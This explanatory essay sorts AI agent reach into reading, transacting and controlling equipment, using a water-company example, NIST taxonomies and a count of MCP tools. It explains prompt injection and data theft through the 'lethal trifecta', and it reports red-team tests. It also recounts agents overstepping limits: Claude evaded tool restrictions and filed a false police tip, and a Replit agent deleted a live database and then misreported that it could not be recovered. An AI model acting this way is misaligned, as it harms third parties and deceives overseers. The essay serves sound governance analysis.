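# Three grades of software reach: reading information, making transactions and controlling physical equipment

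## Software agents and the three grades of reach

A software agent is a program that pursues a task by choosing its own steps and using tools to carry them out. Its reach is everything outside itself that it can observe or change through its connections. Some agents can only look things up. Others can place orders and spend money, and a few can start motors, open valves or move a robot arm. These kinds of reach carry different risks, which a count of connected systems doesn't show. An agent with read-only access to twenty databases may have less power over events than one that can use a single payment account or control a single pump.

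### Agents, tools and interfaces

The word "agent" predates the current products. Russell and Norvig, in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their standard textbook on artificial intelligence, define an agent as anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A human's sensors include eyes and ears, and the actuators include hands, legs and voice. A robot might have cameras and motors. A software agent receives keystrokes, file contents and network packets, and it acts by displaying output, writing files and sending packets. Russell and Norvig mean the definition as a tool for analysing systems, not as a strict division between agents and non-agents. Even a pocket calculator fits it, though viewing a calculator as an agent does not help us understand it.

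A network packet can carry a weather query, a payment or a command to a motor, so the textbook picture shows that a software agent acts but not what its actions do outside the machine. In another textbook account, *Agents Situated in Environments*, Poole and Mackworth (2023) contrast robots, which have physical sensors and actuators, with software agents, which act in a purely computational environment. The contrast is useful for teaching, but it doesn't clearly place a program that has no body yet moves water by sending packets to a pump controller.

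Most new agents run on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text. On its own, the model can only write. It becomes an agent when developers add software, often called scaffolding, that gives it tools. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) defines a tool as a function that the agent can call to access, analyse or modify something outside itself.

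In a tool call, the scaffolding first gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the details it needs. The model writes a short request that names one tool and fills in the details, such as the tank-level tool and "east tank". The scaffolding runs the tool and returns the result as text, perhaps "41 per cent full", and the model chooses its next step. The model affects the outside world only through such tools, so one can try to list what it can reach, although Stein points out that agents that build their own tools can lengthen the list without human effort.

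Many tools rely on an application programming interface, or API. The *Glossary* on the US government's data portal defines an API as a set of definitions of the ways one piece of software communicates with another. In practice, an API accepts only a limited set of requests. A supplier's API might allow software to request a price, place an order or check a delivery date, and reject anything else. Some agents instead use screens meant for people, clicking and typing.

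### The three grades

Each grade names a kind of effect that an agent's interfaces permit.

- Reading: the agent can obtain information from a system without having authority to change it.
- Transacting: the agent can perform acts that change someone's legal rights or duties, such as a payment, an order or a contract.
- Actuating: the agent can make equipment move, heat, switch or flow by a command that no person has to carry out.

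Suppose a town water company sets up an agent to help run its works. If the agent can look up customer accounts and sensor readings of the water levels in the storage tanks, it has the reading grade. If it can order chlorine for disinfecting the water, so that the company owes the supplier money, it has the transacting grade. If it can send a command to an electric pump's controller to start pumping water into the tanks, it has the actuating grade.

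The chlorine order and the pump command are both short messages to another computer, but their effects have little in common. The order creates an obligation, but no chlorine moves until people at the supplier load a lorry and drive it over. The pump command makes the water start to rise straight away, without creating an obligation to anyone.

The word "grade" suggests that each level of reach includes the ones below it, which is only partly true. The company could give an agent control of a pump but no way to buy anything, or a purchasing account but no view of the pumps. Many changes also fit neither reading nor transacting. An agent that corrects the spelling of a customer's street or deletes an old log changes a digital record without in itself altering anyone's rights or duties. Such a change is called a non-binding write.

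### Reach, autonomy and capability

An agent's reach is how much it can affect. Reach is different from skill and from the ability to work without supervision, although people may mean any of the three when they call an agent powerful.

Stein draws similar lines, calling the set of actions an agent can take in the world its "action space" and holding that the agent's tools define it. Autonomy, the ability to fulfil tasks without outside direction, depends on the system's configuration. Alexa and Siri ask the user for input at most steps, whereas a user can set Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to take many steps from one instruction. Stein's third property is goal complexity, the ability to break a large objective into steps and adapt the plan over time. It depends on the underlying model and its memory, and it is one part of what people usually mean by capability.

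At the water company, an agent's autonomy can vary independently of its reach. An agent that monitors the tank levels overnight without supervision has a good deal of autonomy but very little reach. One that may start a pump only after an operator clicks "approve" has the actuating grade of reach but hardly any autonomy. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) sets out six levels of autonomy, from a system that can act only as its principal (the person or body it serves) dictates to one that performs every task without oversight. It treats an agent's effect on its surroundings separately, as "efficacy", with its own scale. As an example, it compares a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute trades worth millions of dollars, though the second need not be any more intelligent than the first.

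The agent controls the pump even if a person must click "approve" before the pump starts. The definition of actuation depends on what carries out the command, and here the equipment does; the operator only permits it. This is also a practical place to draw the line, because approval is often just a setting. Claude Code, as Stein notes, has a mode that skips its permission checks, and an agent in that mode has the same tools as before. The water company could likewise remove its approval step without connecting anything new. Poole and Mackworth describe a "semi-autonomous" agent as one with a human in the loop who may carry out the task. If the operator had to walk to the pump house and throw the switch, the agent would not control the pump, because it could not start it without that person.

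An agent's capability also varies separately from its reach. A weak model that controls a pump may run it at the wrong time and overflow a tank, while a very strong model that can only read tank levels may forecast tomorrow's demand very well but cannot move any water itself. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made a related point when it announced an initiative on agent standards in 2026. It wrote that agents' usefulness is constrained by their ability to interact with external systems and internal data, in a passage reproduced in OODA Loop's *NIST Agentic AI Initiative Looks to Get Handle on Security*.

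Reach and capability are not entirely separate. A tool that runs arbitrary code is far more useful to a model that programs well than to one that programs badly, so a tool may grant more reach than a particular model can use.

### One model under different permissions

Suppose the water company runs three copies of the same model. The copy at the customer desk has a read-only login to the accounts and tank levels. The copy in the purchasing office has a login to the chlorine supplier's ordering system, and the copy in the control room can send start and stop commands to a pump. An evaluator who tested the model without these connections would get the same scores for all three and could not tell which copy was able to flood a street. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note more generally that the profiles of agents built on the same underlying model "may vary hugely" with their environment and the tools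 that developers attach.

An agent's reach depends as much on its permissions as on its tools. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes an agent's action space in terms of the tools it may use and its permissions on those tools. For example, the same database code may let an agent only read records or also edit them, depending on its login. The framework also distinguishes agents by whether they can reach a sandbox (an isolated space that cannot affect any other system), the organisation's internal systems, or external services.

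An agent's list of tools may not show everything it can reach. In an example from Stein, ChatGPT can open a user's files in Google Drive only if the user enables a dedicated Drive tool, a browser tool together with the Google login, or a code-running tool together with API tokens, which work as passwords for programs. All three give access to the same files, but only the first has "Drive" in its name. The browser and the code runner are general-purpose tools that can open an unrestricted range of systems, so the agent's reach through them depends on the credentials it has or can find. If the customer-desk agent uses a browser that someone has left logged in to the chlorine supplier's site, it can place an order even though nobody gave it a tool for buying. IMDA describes agents that operate a computer and browser as able to take any action on them that a human can.

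### The NIST taxonomy of agent tools

NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, published in August 2025, classifies agent tools. It came out of a workshop that NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) held that January with about 140 experts. The participants identified seven ways to sort tools, including by function, access, severity of possible harms and ease of monitoring. NIST did not settle on one, but worked out two taxonomies as examples. The first sorts tools by function into perception, reasoning and action. The last column of the table below adds the nearest of the three grades.

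| NIST purpose | Type of tool | Some of NIST's examples | Nearest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Sensors | Internal database, internet search, physical world | Reading |
| Reasoning | Planning, analysis, resource management | Calculators, simulations, memory | None, if nothing outside the agent changes |
| Action | Authentication | Login, CAPTCHA (a test to tell people from programs), wallet | Depends on what it unlocks |
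| Action | Computer use | Website interactions | Depends on the site |
| Action | Running code | Code interpreter, file operations | Depends on what the code can contact |
| Action | Software extensions | Calendar, social media API | Often a non-binding write |
| Action | Physical extensions | Robotic arm, laboratory tools | Actuating |
| Action | Human interaction | Phone calls | Depends on what the call commits anyone to |
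| Action | Agent interaction | Sub-agents, third-party agents | Depends on the other agent's reach |

The first and last categories of the two schemes match, since perception tools let an agent read information and physical extensions let it control equipment. Stein uses the same three purposes to sort about 177,000 published agent tools.

NIST's second taxonomy classifies tools by their permissions and by the environment in which the agent works. In this taxonomy, "write" covers any action that changes the state of something.

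| Environment | Read only | Constrained write | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Retrieval-augmented generation (the model looks up documents before it answers) | Use of one application's screen or API | Coding agent in a trusted code repository |
| Untrusted | Deep research (long searches of the open web) | Browser use | Computer use |

This table covers a risk that the three grades leave out. An agent that reads material from strangers may encounter a prompt injection, which is text that someone has planted in the hope that the agent will follow it as an instruction. For example, a water company might give one agent access to the tank sensors and a pump, and another access to the same pump and the inbox for customer complaints. Both agents can read information and control equipment, but anyone with an email address can try to steer the second.

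Neither taxonomy has a class for transactions. The closest item in the first is the wallet, which NIST lists with the login under authentication. An order for chlorine could fall under four of that taxonomy's types: computer use if the agent clicks through the supplier's website, software extensions if it uses the supplier's API, running code if it writes a script, and human interaction if it telephones. The second taxonomy classes both the order and the correction of a street name as writes.

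Engineers' own labels have a similar gap. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, describes four yes-or-no hints for tools: whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether the call is safe to repeat, and whether it deals with an open world of outside parties. A chlorine order and a comment on a public forum get the same four answers, because each changes something, destroys nothing, is unsafe to repeat and involves an outsider. IMDA's examples of what tools do, "writing to files and databases, controlling devices, or performing transactions", come closer to the three grades, but IMDA does not build a classification on them.

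NIST invites others to add finer gradations of write permission, and the three grades can serve as one because they divide writes by their effects outside the computer. A catalogue of tools might still reasonably leave out transactions. A robotic arm is physical equipment whoever operates it, but whether a click on "confirm order" binds the water company depends on whose account is logged in, what authority the company has given and what its contract with the supplier provides, none of which is in the browser tool's code.

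## Read access: what an agent can learn and what harm that allows

Read access lets an agent get information from a system without changing the system's state. When the water company's customer-desk agent looks up an account, it learns the balance and leaves the account unchanged.

### What counts as reading

Almost nothing passes this test if it is taken literally, because most computers keep a record of who reads from them. *HTTP Semantics* (2022), the internet standard for web requests, classes some kinds of request as "safe" because they are essentially read-only. A safe request may still cause changes on the server, as long as the client, the program that sends it, neither asks for nor expects them.

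Most servers add a line to a log after every response. The standard still counts the request as safe, even though the log might one day fill the disk and crash the server, because the client did not ask for the extra line. The same reasoning suits the reading grade. The system's record of its own use may change, but whatever the owner keeps the system for, such as customer accounts or tank levels, must stay the same.

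A paid lookup is harder to classify. Suppose the water company's agent checks new business customers with a credit-reference firm that charges £2 a search. Each search leaves the firm's records unchanged but adds £2 to what the water company owes, so it is both a read and a transaction. Under a flat monthly subscription, the same search would create no new debt and would be only a read. An agent whose tools all look like searches may still be able to run up a bill, and ten thousand searches would cost £20,000. *HTTP Semantics* describes a similar case, in which clicking on an online advertisement charges the advertiser's account. The standard treats the click as safe because the person clicking did not request the charge, whereas the water company agreed to pay for each search.

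A read request can send information out as well as bring it in. An agent that opens a page with a visitor counter has only read the page, since it did not ask for the counter to go up. But the page's owner now knows that someone visited and the exact web address it requested, including any information the agent wrote into that address. *HTTP Semantics* warns web designers about this, because a search form can put sensitive details into the address of the results page.

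Requesting some addresses also triggers an action. The standard gives the example of an address that ends in "do=delete", and makes the site's owner responsible for blocking the action when it arrives as a read request. If the owner doesn't block it, a search engine or an agent that follows links could delete pages. The agent's request would then be a non-binding write, even though it was sent as a read.

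Whether a tool only reads depends on the system it connects to, and the tool's label can be wrong. The Model Context Protocol project warns that an untrusted supplier can label a tool read-only and still have it delete the user's files. Under the protocol, software should assume that an unlabelled tool makes changes, but many suppliers omit the labels and not all software applies that assumption strictly. A login without permission to edit is more dependable than a label, because the database rejects the change whichever tool sends it.

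### Disclosure

The most direct harm from read access is disclosure, in which private information reaches someone with no right to it. Disclosure requires both private data that the agent can read and a route from the agent to the outsider. The customer-desk agent discloses nothing if it shows accounts only to clerks who may already see them. If the company puts the same agent on its public telephone line, a persuasive caller might get a neighbour's balance and address from it. The agent has the same read access in both cases, so read-only access is safe only if the company also restricts where the output goes.

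It is hard to block every route by which an agent could send out information. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls the possible routes "almost limitless". Any tool that can make a web request can pass information to whoever receives the request, and so can a link from the agent when the user clicks it. A browser that an organisation allows only for looking things up can therefore also send information out.

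OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional ChatGPT setting that reduces the risk of data leaks by restricting what ChatGPT can do. The setting limits browsing to stored copies of web pages, stops ChatGPT from fetching images from the web, and disables its agent mode and long research reports. For organisations that connect other apps, OpenAI rates read actions in trusted apps as less likely to leak data than write actions, because they create no side effect for an attacker to see, but it adds that they can still supply the sensitive data an attacker wants. OpenAI does not guarantee that the setting will prevent all leaks.

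### Prompt injection

An outsider may be able to get the data without talking to the agent, by planting a prompt injection in something the agent reads. Willison, who helped to popularise the term, distinguishes prompt injection, in which the user is normally the victim, from jailbreaking, in which users persuade a model to break its own rules.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this weakness with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending their own commands separately from the form's contents, so that the database never treats the contents as a command. A language model is vulnerable because it has no such separation. It receives the developer's instructions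 and the stranger's document as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next.

Developers can train a model to prioritize its real instructions, or mark which parts of the text are data. David C expects such measures to make attacks less likely but never to rule them out, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its own privileges on their behalf.

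A prompt injection can do damage even if the agent has no way to send anything out. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and one candidate hides an instruction in a CV for the model to approve it. The recruiter gets a false score, even though the model changes no records and leaks no secrets. At the water company, an agent that summarises the complaints inbox could leave out reports of a burst main because of a sentence planted in one email. Lockdown Mode does not prevent this kind of harm, as OpenAI acknowledges, because a file the user uploads can still contain instructions that distort the answer.

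David C advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. The article also repeats a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. The water company would not let a member of the public browse its customer accounts, so under this rule an agent should not be able to browse those accounts while reading the public's emails.

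### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can place instructions in the untrusted content that direct it to fetch the private data and send it to the attacker. The theft fails if any of the three is missing.

No part of the trifecta requires permission to change a record. Suppose the customer-desk agent has a read-only login to the accounts, can read the complaints inbox and can look things up on the web. Each of those tools could accurately be labelled read-only, yet together they are enough for the theft. The Model Context Protocol project therefore treats risk as a property of the session, meaning all the tools an agent has available at once. A tool for searching emails, for example, is neither safe nor dangerous on its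 own. The protocol makes it easy to combine tools from different suppliers, so users can assemble the trifecta without noticing.

The trifecta covers data theft but not every harm from prompt injection. The hidden line in the CV works without any outside communication, and a stranger could misuse an agent that reads the complaints inbox and controls a pump even if the agent holds no private data.

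Operators can break the combination by removing one part. Willison argues in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* that the ability to send data out is usually the easiest part to remove, because an assistant that cannot see its user's files or any outside material is not much use. He welcomed Lockdown Mode in June 2026 partly because fixed rules enforce it, rather than another AI system that an attacker might also fool.

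Fixed rules can have gaps too. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul had got Claude, Anthropic's assistant, to leak a user's name, home city and employer using only its tool for reading web pages. To prevent such leaks, Anthropic had already restricted which addresses the tool could visit, and it has since tightened the restriction.

The alternative is to keep all three parts and make the agent resist planted instructions. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test this in Claude Code using "auto mode", which screens the agent's actions instead of asking the user to approve each one. The testers made 720 attempts across 72 scenarios, and none succeeded against three of Anthropic's 2026 models. That is a large improvement on mid-2025, when Willison could list more than a dozen products known to have this kind of flaw. Still, 72 scenarios cannot cover everything an attacker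 might invent, and Willison wants more independent confirmation before calling the problem solved.

Asking a person to approve each action is not a reliable substitute. Anthropic also reported a study of 1,053 paid testers in which experimenters replaced one approval request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of testers refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89 per cent of these commands.

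### Information that helps someone do harm

An agent's own user may learn from it how to do something harmful. Blocking the agent's contact with outsiders does not prevent this. Removing its read access may not help much either, because a language model can answer many questions from what it learned in training. How much harm the answers allow depends on whether a lack of information was stopping the user.

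*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory. The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the ordinary internet and 77 to also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants received training only in laboratory safety and had to work out for themselves which materials they needed.

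The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The table compares the results with what people had expected.

| Measure | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Researchers' planning assumption for the core tasks | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters for the core tasks | 27.0% | 12.0% |
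| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Chance could easily explain the difference on the core tasks (P = 0.759). No single task showed a statistically significant difference across all participants, though growing cells came close (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the group with models did significantly better at growing cells.

The models may have helped modestly, but the trial was too small to confirm it. So few people finished the core tasks that, even if the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues later pooled results from all the tasks and estimated that models make success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling. People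 with models also tended to get further through the procedures before they stopped.

Both groups in the trial had internet access, so the results don't show that information is unimportant. They suggest that adding a mid-2025 model to the web did not remove the main obstacles for these novices. One obstacle was probably hands-on skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may teach sterile technique better than text does. Correct information was also scarce. In the DNA task, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials, and novices would have struggled to notice.

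Models helped far more with work at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet, across eight sets of problems relevant to biological security. On three of the four sets that experts had also attempted, the novices with models beat the experts, who had only the internet. The people and tasks differed from those in the laboratory trial, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, the contrast fits the view that answering questions better does not necessarily mean being able to complete an experiment.

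The trial cannot show what later models would do. Much stronger ones have come out since, and a model that chose the right DNA fragments would remove one of the obstacles these novices faced. Hong and colleagues also expect people to get better at using models for help, and advise against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. But they supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which a novice acting alone would have to obtain.

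### Reading as a separate legal power

Some laws already treat reading as a separate power. The EU's second Payment Services Directive, or PSD2 (European Parliament and Council, *Directive (EU) 2015/2366*, 2015), gives customers the right to use an "account information service" with any payment account that is accessible online. Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, describes this in *AIS and/or PIS combined with other payment or e-money services* as an online service that brings together information on a customer's payment accounts. Payment initiation, which starts a transfer of money, is a separate service.

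Under Article 67 of the directive, an account information service needs the customer's explicit consent. It must identify itself to the bank each time it connects, may look only at the accounts the customer has designated, and may not ask for sensitive payment data. It may use and store the information only to provide the service the customer requested. A careful operator would likewise restrict both what an agent reads and what happens to the information afterwards. However, a rule about purposes binds the company and does not by itself stop text written by a stranger from redirecting the company's software.

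Australia's Consumer Data Right, enacted in 2019, lets customers share the data that businesses hold about them with accredited firms, first in banking and then in energy. Neilsen explains in *Treasury Laws Amendment (Consumer Data Right) Bill 2022*, a briefing for the Australian Parliament, that customers could at first consent only to "read only" access. A firm might work out that a household would save money with another energy supplier, but it could not use the scheme to make the switch. The government proposed a separate bill to add that power, called "action initiation". Neilsen quotes two academics, Natalia Jevglevskaja and Ross Buckley, who called the scheme "inchoate" without it because the scheme needed the power to act in order to change commercial behaviour.

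## Changing digital records without entering a transaction

An agent can do useful work, or a lot of damage, by editing a file, deleting a database, sending a message or changing who has access to a system. These non-binding writes go beyond reading, but they neither make a transaction nor control physical equipment. A classification could add a fourth grade for them, or keep three grades and treat each write as a possible step towards a transaction or a movement of equipment.

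### Where non-binding writes begin and end

Whether an edit is a non-binding write depends on what responds to it. Suppose the water company's control software reads a target tank level from a settings file and runs the pump until the water reaches that level. If an agent raises the target in the file from 60 to 90 per cent, the pump starts without anyone intervening, so the edit is actuation. If the target is instead in a planning spreadsheet that an engineer looks at once a week, the same edit is a non-binding write.

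Messages vary in the same way. An email asking the chlorine supplier for its opening hours binds nobody, while one accepting its quote may create a contract.

Deleting a record usually doesn't change what anyone owes. If an agent wiped the customer accounts, customers would still owe for the water they had used, though the company might struggle to prove how much. The company might also be able to sue the agent's supplier, but that claim would arise from the damage, as it would if a contractor knocked down a wall, whereas an order for chlorine creates a debt directly.

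Changing permissions affects what an agent can do later. If the purchasing agent edits an access list to give itself a login to the pump controller, the edit doesn't start the pump, but the agent now has the actuating grade. Running code is even harder to classify because its effect depends on the code. A script can correct a spelling, place an order or start the pump.

### A count of 177,436 agent tools

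In March 2026 Stein, at the UK AI Security Institute, published a study of 177,436 public tools created since November 2024. The tools came from MCP servers, small programs that offer one or more tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. Stein searched the code-sharing site GitHub for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star, and added servers from the Smithery registry. Stein used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, to check that each project was a real server and to list its tools from the written description. Removing duplicates and unsuitable projects reduced the 73,338 candidates to 19,388 servers.

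The same model then sorted the tools into perception, reasoning and action, following the NIST taxonomy. Action covers anything that directly changes something outside the agent, so editing a file counts, as does making a payment or commanding a drone. Fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 items, and they agreed with the model 81 per cent of the time. Their kappa score was 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

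Stein estimated use from download counts on NPM and PyPI, two public libraries of software packages. The counts covered 3,854 of the servers, which had 42,498 tools in total.

| Type of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

These download shares cover the whole period. The monthly share of action tools rose from 27 per cent in November 2024 to 65 per cent in February 2026. For tools from registered companies, it rose from 21 to 71 per cent. Tools for particular programs drove the early growth, and tools for operating a browser or a whole computer drove more of it later. Classifier mistakes could make any one of these shares too high or too low, but they would not produce so large a rise unless the mistakes changed over time.

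Most of the action tools probably make non-binding writes, although Stein did not sort them that way. Tools for software development and other IT work made up 67 per cent of the total, and servers for such work received 90 per cent of downloads. Servers that can handle payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, only about 8 per cent of all servers. The total number of public tools grew about 36-fold over the same thirteen months, from 4,888, so payment servers grew at roughly the same rate. Some of these servers may only display invoices or past payments, since Stein's scale for payment servers starts with that kind and, according to a chart caption, the count covers servers with any payment tool.

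Stein also estimated the stakes of each tool from a survey that asks American workers how much their decisions affect other people and their employer. Most action tools supported medium-stakes jobs such as systems administration. Finance was an exception, with more tools for high-stakes jobs than the general pattern predicted. Other fields had few high-stakes tools, though these included some for managing medication, filing taxes and navigating drones. A job's rating is only a rough guide to what a tool can do, because the tools for a medium-stakes job like systems administration include ones that delete databases.

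### What the download figures leave out

Download counts treat a developer who installs a server once and calls it a thousand times the same as one who installs it and never runs it. Stein also had to assume that each installation meant one use of every tool on the server. If a server offers one tool that reads files and another that edits them, an agent that only reads still adds to the action total. The rise from 27 to 65 per cent is therefore good evidence that developers increasingly install servers that let agents change things, but weaker evidence of what the agents then do.

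The counts exclude private tools. A water company, for example, has little reason to publish a connection between an agent and its own systems, so Stein treats the counts as a lower bound. The download figures also leave out remote servers and copies that companies store internally, and they overrepresent programmers. IT tools made up 90 per cent of downloads but about 80 per cent of recorded uses on Smithery. About half of the action-tool downloads with a known location came from the United States, a fifth from Western Europe and 5 per cent from China, but those figures come from PyPI, whose users are mostly Western.

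### Browsers and code runners

General-purpose tools were only 14.3 per cent of the published tools but 45.4 per cent of downloads. Their share of downloads rose from 41 to 50 per cent over the period, and 94 per cent of general-purpose server downloads were of servers that could act. Narrow tools, restricted to a setting such as a single API, accounted for 95 per cent of perception tool downloads. The line between general and narrow tools is uncertain, because people agreed with the classifier on it only 72 per cent of the time.

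An agent can use one browser for all three grades. The water company's agent could use it to check the price of chlorine, order ten drums and, if the pump controller has a web page for operators, start the pump. A code runner could do the same by sending the requests from a script. In either case, a catalogue would list a single tool for all three grades.

Some of Stein's worked examples for the classifier show the problem. In one, a tool called "execute_trade" counts as a software extension, the same type as calendars. In another, Desktop Commander, a server that can run any command on a computer, is rated as having no payment function, which is fair given its description. But if the computer is logged in to a bank, an agent may be able to pay a bill through Desktop Commander, and the count of payment servers would not include Desktop Commander.

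An agent's grade has to depend on the logins and network connections that particular agent has. If an assessor gave every browser the highest grade it could reach, a travel assistant would be graded as controlling industrial equipment.

General-purpose tools are also harder to restrict. An operator can block a tool that only transfers cryptocurrency without losing other functions, but blocking a browser stops its harmless uses too. Claude Code lets users permit or block specific tools and asks them to review risky uses of general ones, such as fetching data from websites. Stein expects this review to become laborious as general-purpose tools spread. He suggests that permission could depend on the context of each tool call, with a person required to authenticate large transfers. Such a rule would work only if the software could detect that a series of clicks amounts to a transfer.

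### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by its model Claude. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its page-fetching tool. Some cases involved websites of US government agencies.

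Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about an unsolved killing to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about the killing and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the website gave no description of the killer.

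Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying things and making destructive submissions, but not from sending forms in general. A false tip creates no debt and deletes no data, so neither the ban on purchases nor the ban on destructive submissions covered it. Many other web forms would also fall outside both bans.

The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, nearly twelve weeks later, and they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that they then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. That fits what happened in Philadelphia, but the tip didn't reach detectives because it was marked as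 spam, not because of any limit on the agent. If they had received it, they might have wasted days on it or suspected an innocent person.

A link-shortening service stores a record that forwards visitors from a short link to a longer address. Creating that record doesn't commit anyone to a transaction or control any equipment, but in the link-shortening cases it helped the agent read more. A non-binding change to a record can therefore be a step towards reading information, as well as towards making a purchase or controlling a machine.

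### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing a programming agent from the company Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze", wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had told it to make no changes. The freeze evidently left the agent with permission to change the database, so the data was safe only if the agent obeyed. SFist (2025) reported that, by Lemkin's account, the agent also fabricated reports and user data and claimed that recovery was impossible.

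Lemkin recovered the data by running a rollback against the agent's advice, as the engineer Vanlightly recounts. Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, describes a rollback that returns an app, including its database, to an earlier checkpoint. If Lemkin had believed the agent's false message, the loss might have been permanent.

Stein cites the deletion among incidents that happened because agents had tools for irreversible actions, but the rollback reversed it. Whether a deletion is permanent depends largely on whether someone keeps a copy that the agent cannot delete. A delete tool's description will not usually include that information.

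### Whether to add a fourth grade

Both incidents support adding a separate grade for non-binding writes. Neither the Replit deletion nor the tip led to a payment or moved a machine, so a scheme that treated writes only as steps towards those outcomes would give the deletion no weight, even though Lemkin temporarily lost a working database. Non-binding writes also need their own safeguards, because a backup can restore a deleted account but cannot reverse a payment or drain a flooded street. A named grade might also have reminded whoever wrote Claude's instructions that they should cover forms.

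An operator who knew only that an agent had the new grade would know very little about the danger, because the grade would cover writes as different as correcting a spelling, wiping a database and granting a login to the pump. Many serious writes are also dangerous mainly because of what follows. If a thief gets an agent to replace the chlorine supplier's bank details with the thief's own, the edit creates no obligation, and the company loses money only when a clerk pays the next invoice.

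Writing a new tool also only changes files, but it can extend what other agents can reach. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 28 per cent of the MCP servers. Among newly created servers, the share rose from 6 per cent in January 2025 to 62 per cent in February 2026.

It seems better to keep the three grades and record non-binding writes alongside them than to add a fourth grade between reading and transacting. A fourth grade would suggest that every write is less serious than every purchase, but losing the customer database is worse than buying one extra drum of chlorine. It would be more useful to record, for each write an agent can make, whether someone can undo it and who or what acts on the changed record next. Stein similarly proposes that future studies might separate actions by how long they last, how reversible they are and how much they matter. The water company could then let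 an agent correct street names freely, but have a person check any change to a supplier's bank details before the next payment.

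## Binding transactions by software

When the water company's purchasing agent orders chlorine, the company owes the supplier money as soon as the contract forms. An act that directly changes legal rights or duties, as this one does, is a binding transaction.

### Legal power

In 1913 the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld defined the legal "power" behind such acts as the ability to change legal relations by one's own voluntary act. The owner of a bicycle, for example, can give it away, which ends the owner's rights in it and creates new ones for someone else. Hohfeld used "liability" for the position of a person whose legal relations someone else can change. In this sense the word doesn't imply that the person has done wrong or owes money.

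Suppose A writes to B offering to sell a piece of land for $10,000. Until A withdraws the offer, B can create a contract by posting a letter of acceptance. Hohfeld reckoned that if the land is worth $15,000, this power is worth about $5,000 to B. An agent that only makes offers can therefore let others bind its owner to a contract. If the water company's agent emails a scrap dealer offering an old pump for £500, the dealer may be able to bind the company to the sale by replying "yes".

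People also use legal powers to end obligations. An agent with only an email account might cancel the company's flood insurance, give notice on a lease or release a customer from a debt. None of these actions moves money, so a review of the agent's payment tools would miss them, but losing the insurance could cost far more than an unwanted drum of chlorine.

Hohfeld also separated power from permission. A landowner who has promised Y not to sell to Z still has the power to sell to Z, but breaks the promise by doing so. The same distinction applies to software. The water company may instruct its agent never to spend more than £1,000 on one order. If the supplier, unaware of the instruction, accepts a £5,000 order from the company's login, the company may well have to pay. A £1,000 order limit on the company's account with the supplier would be more dependable, because the supplier's system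 would reject the order.

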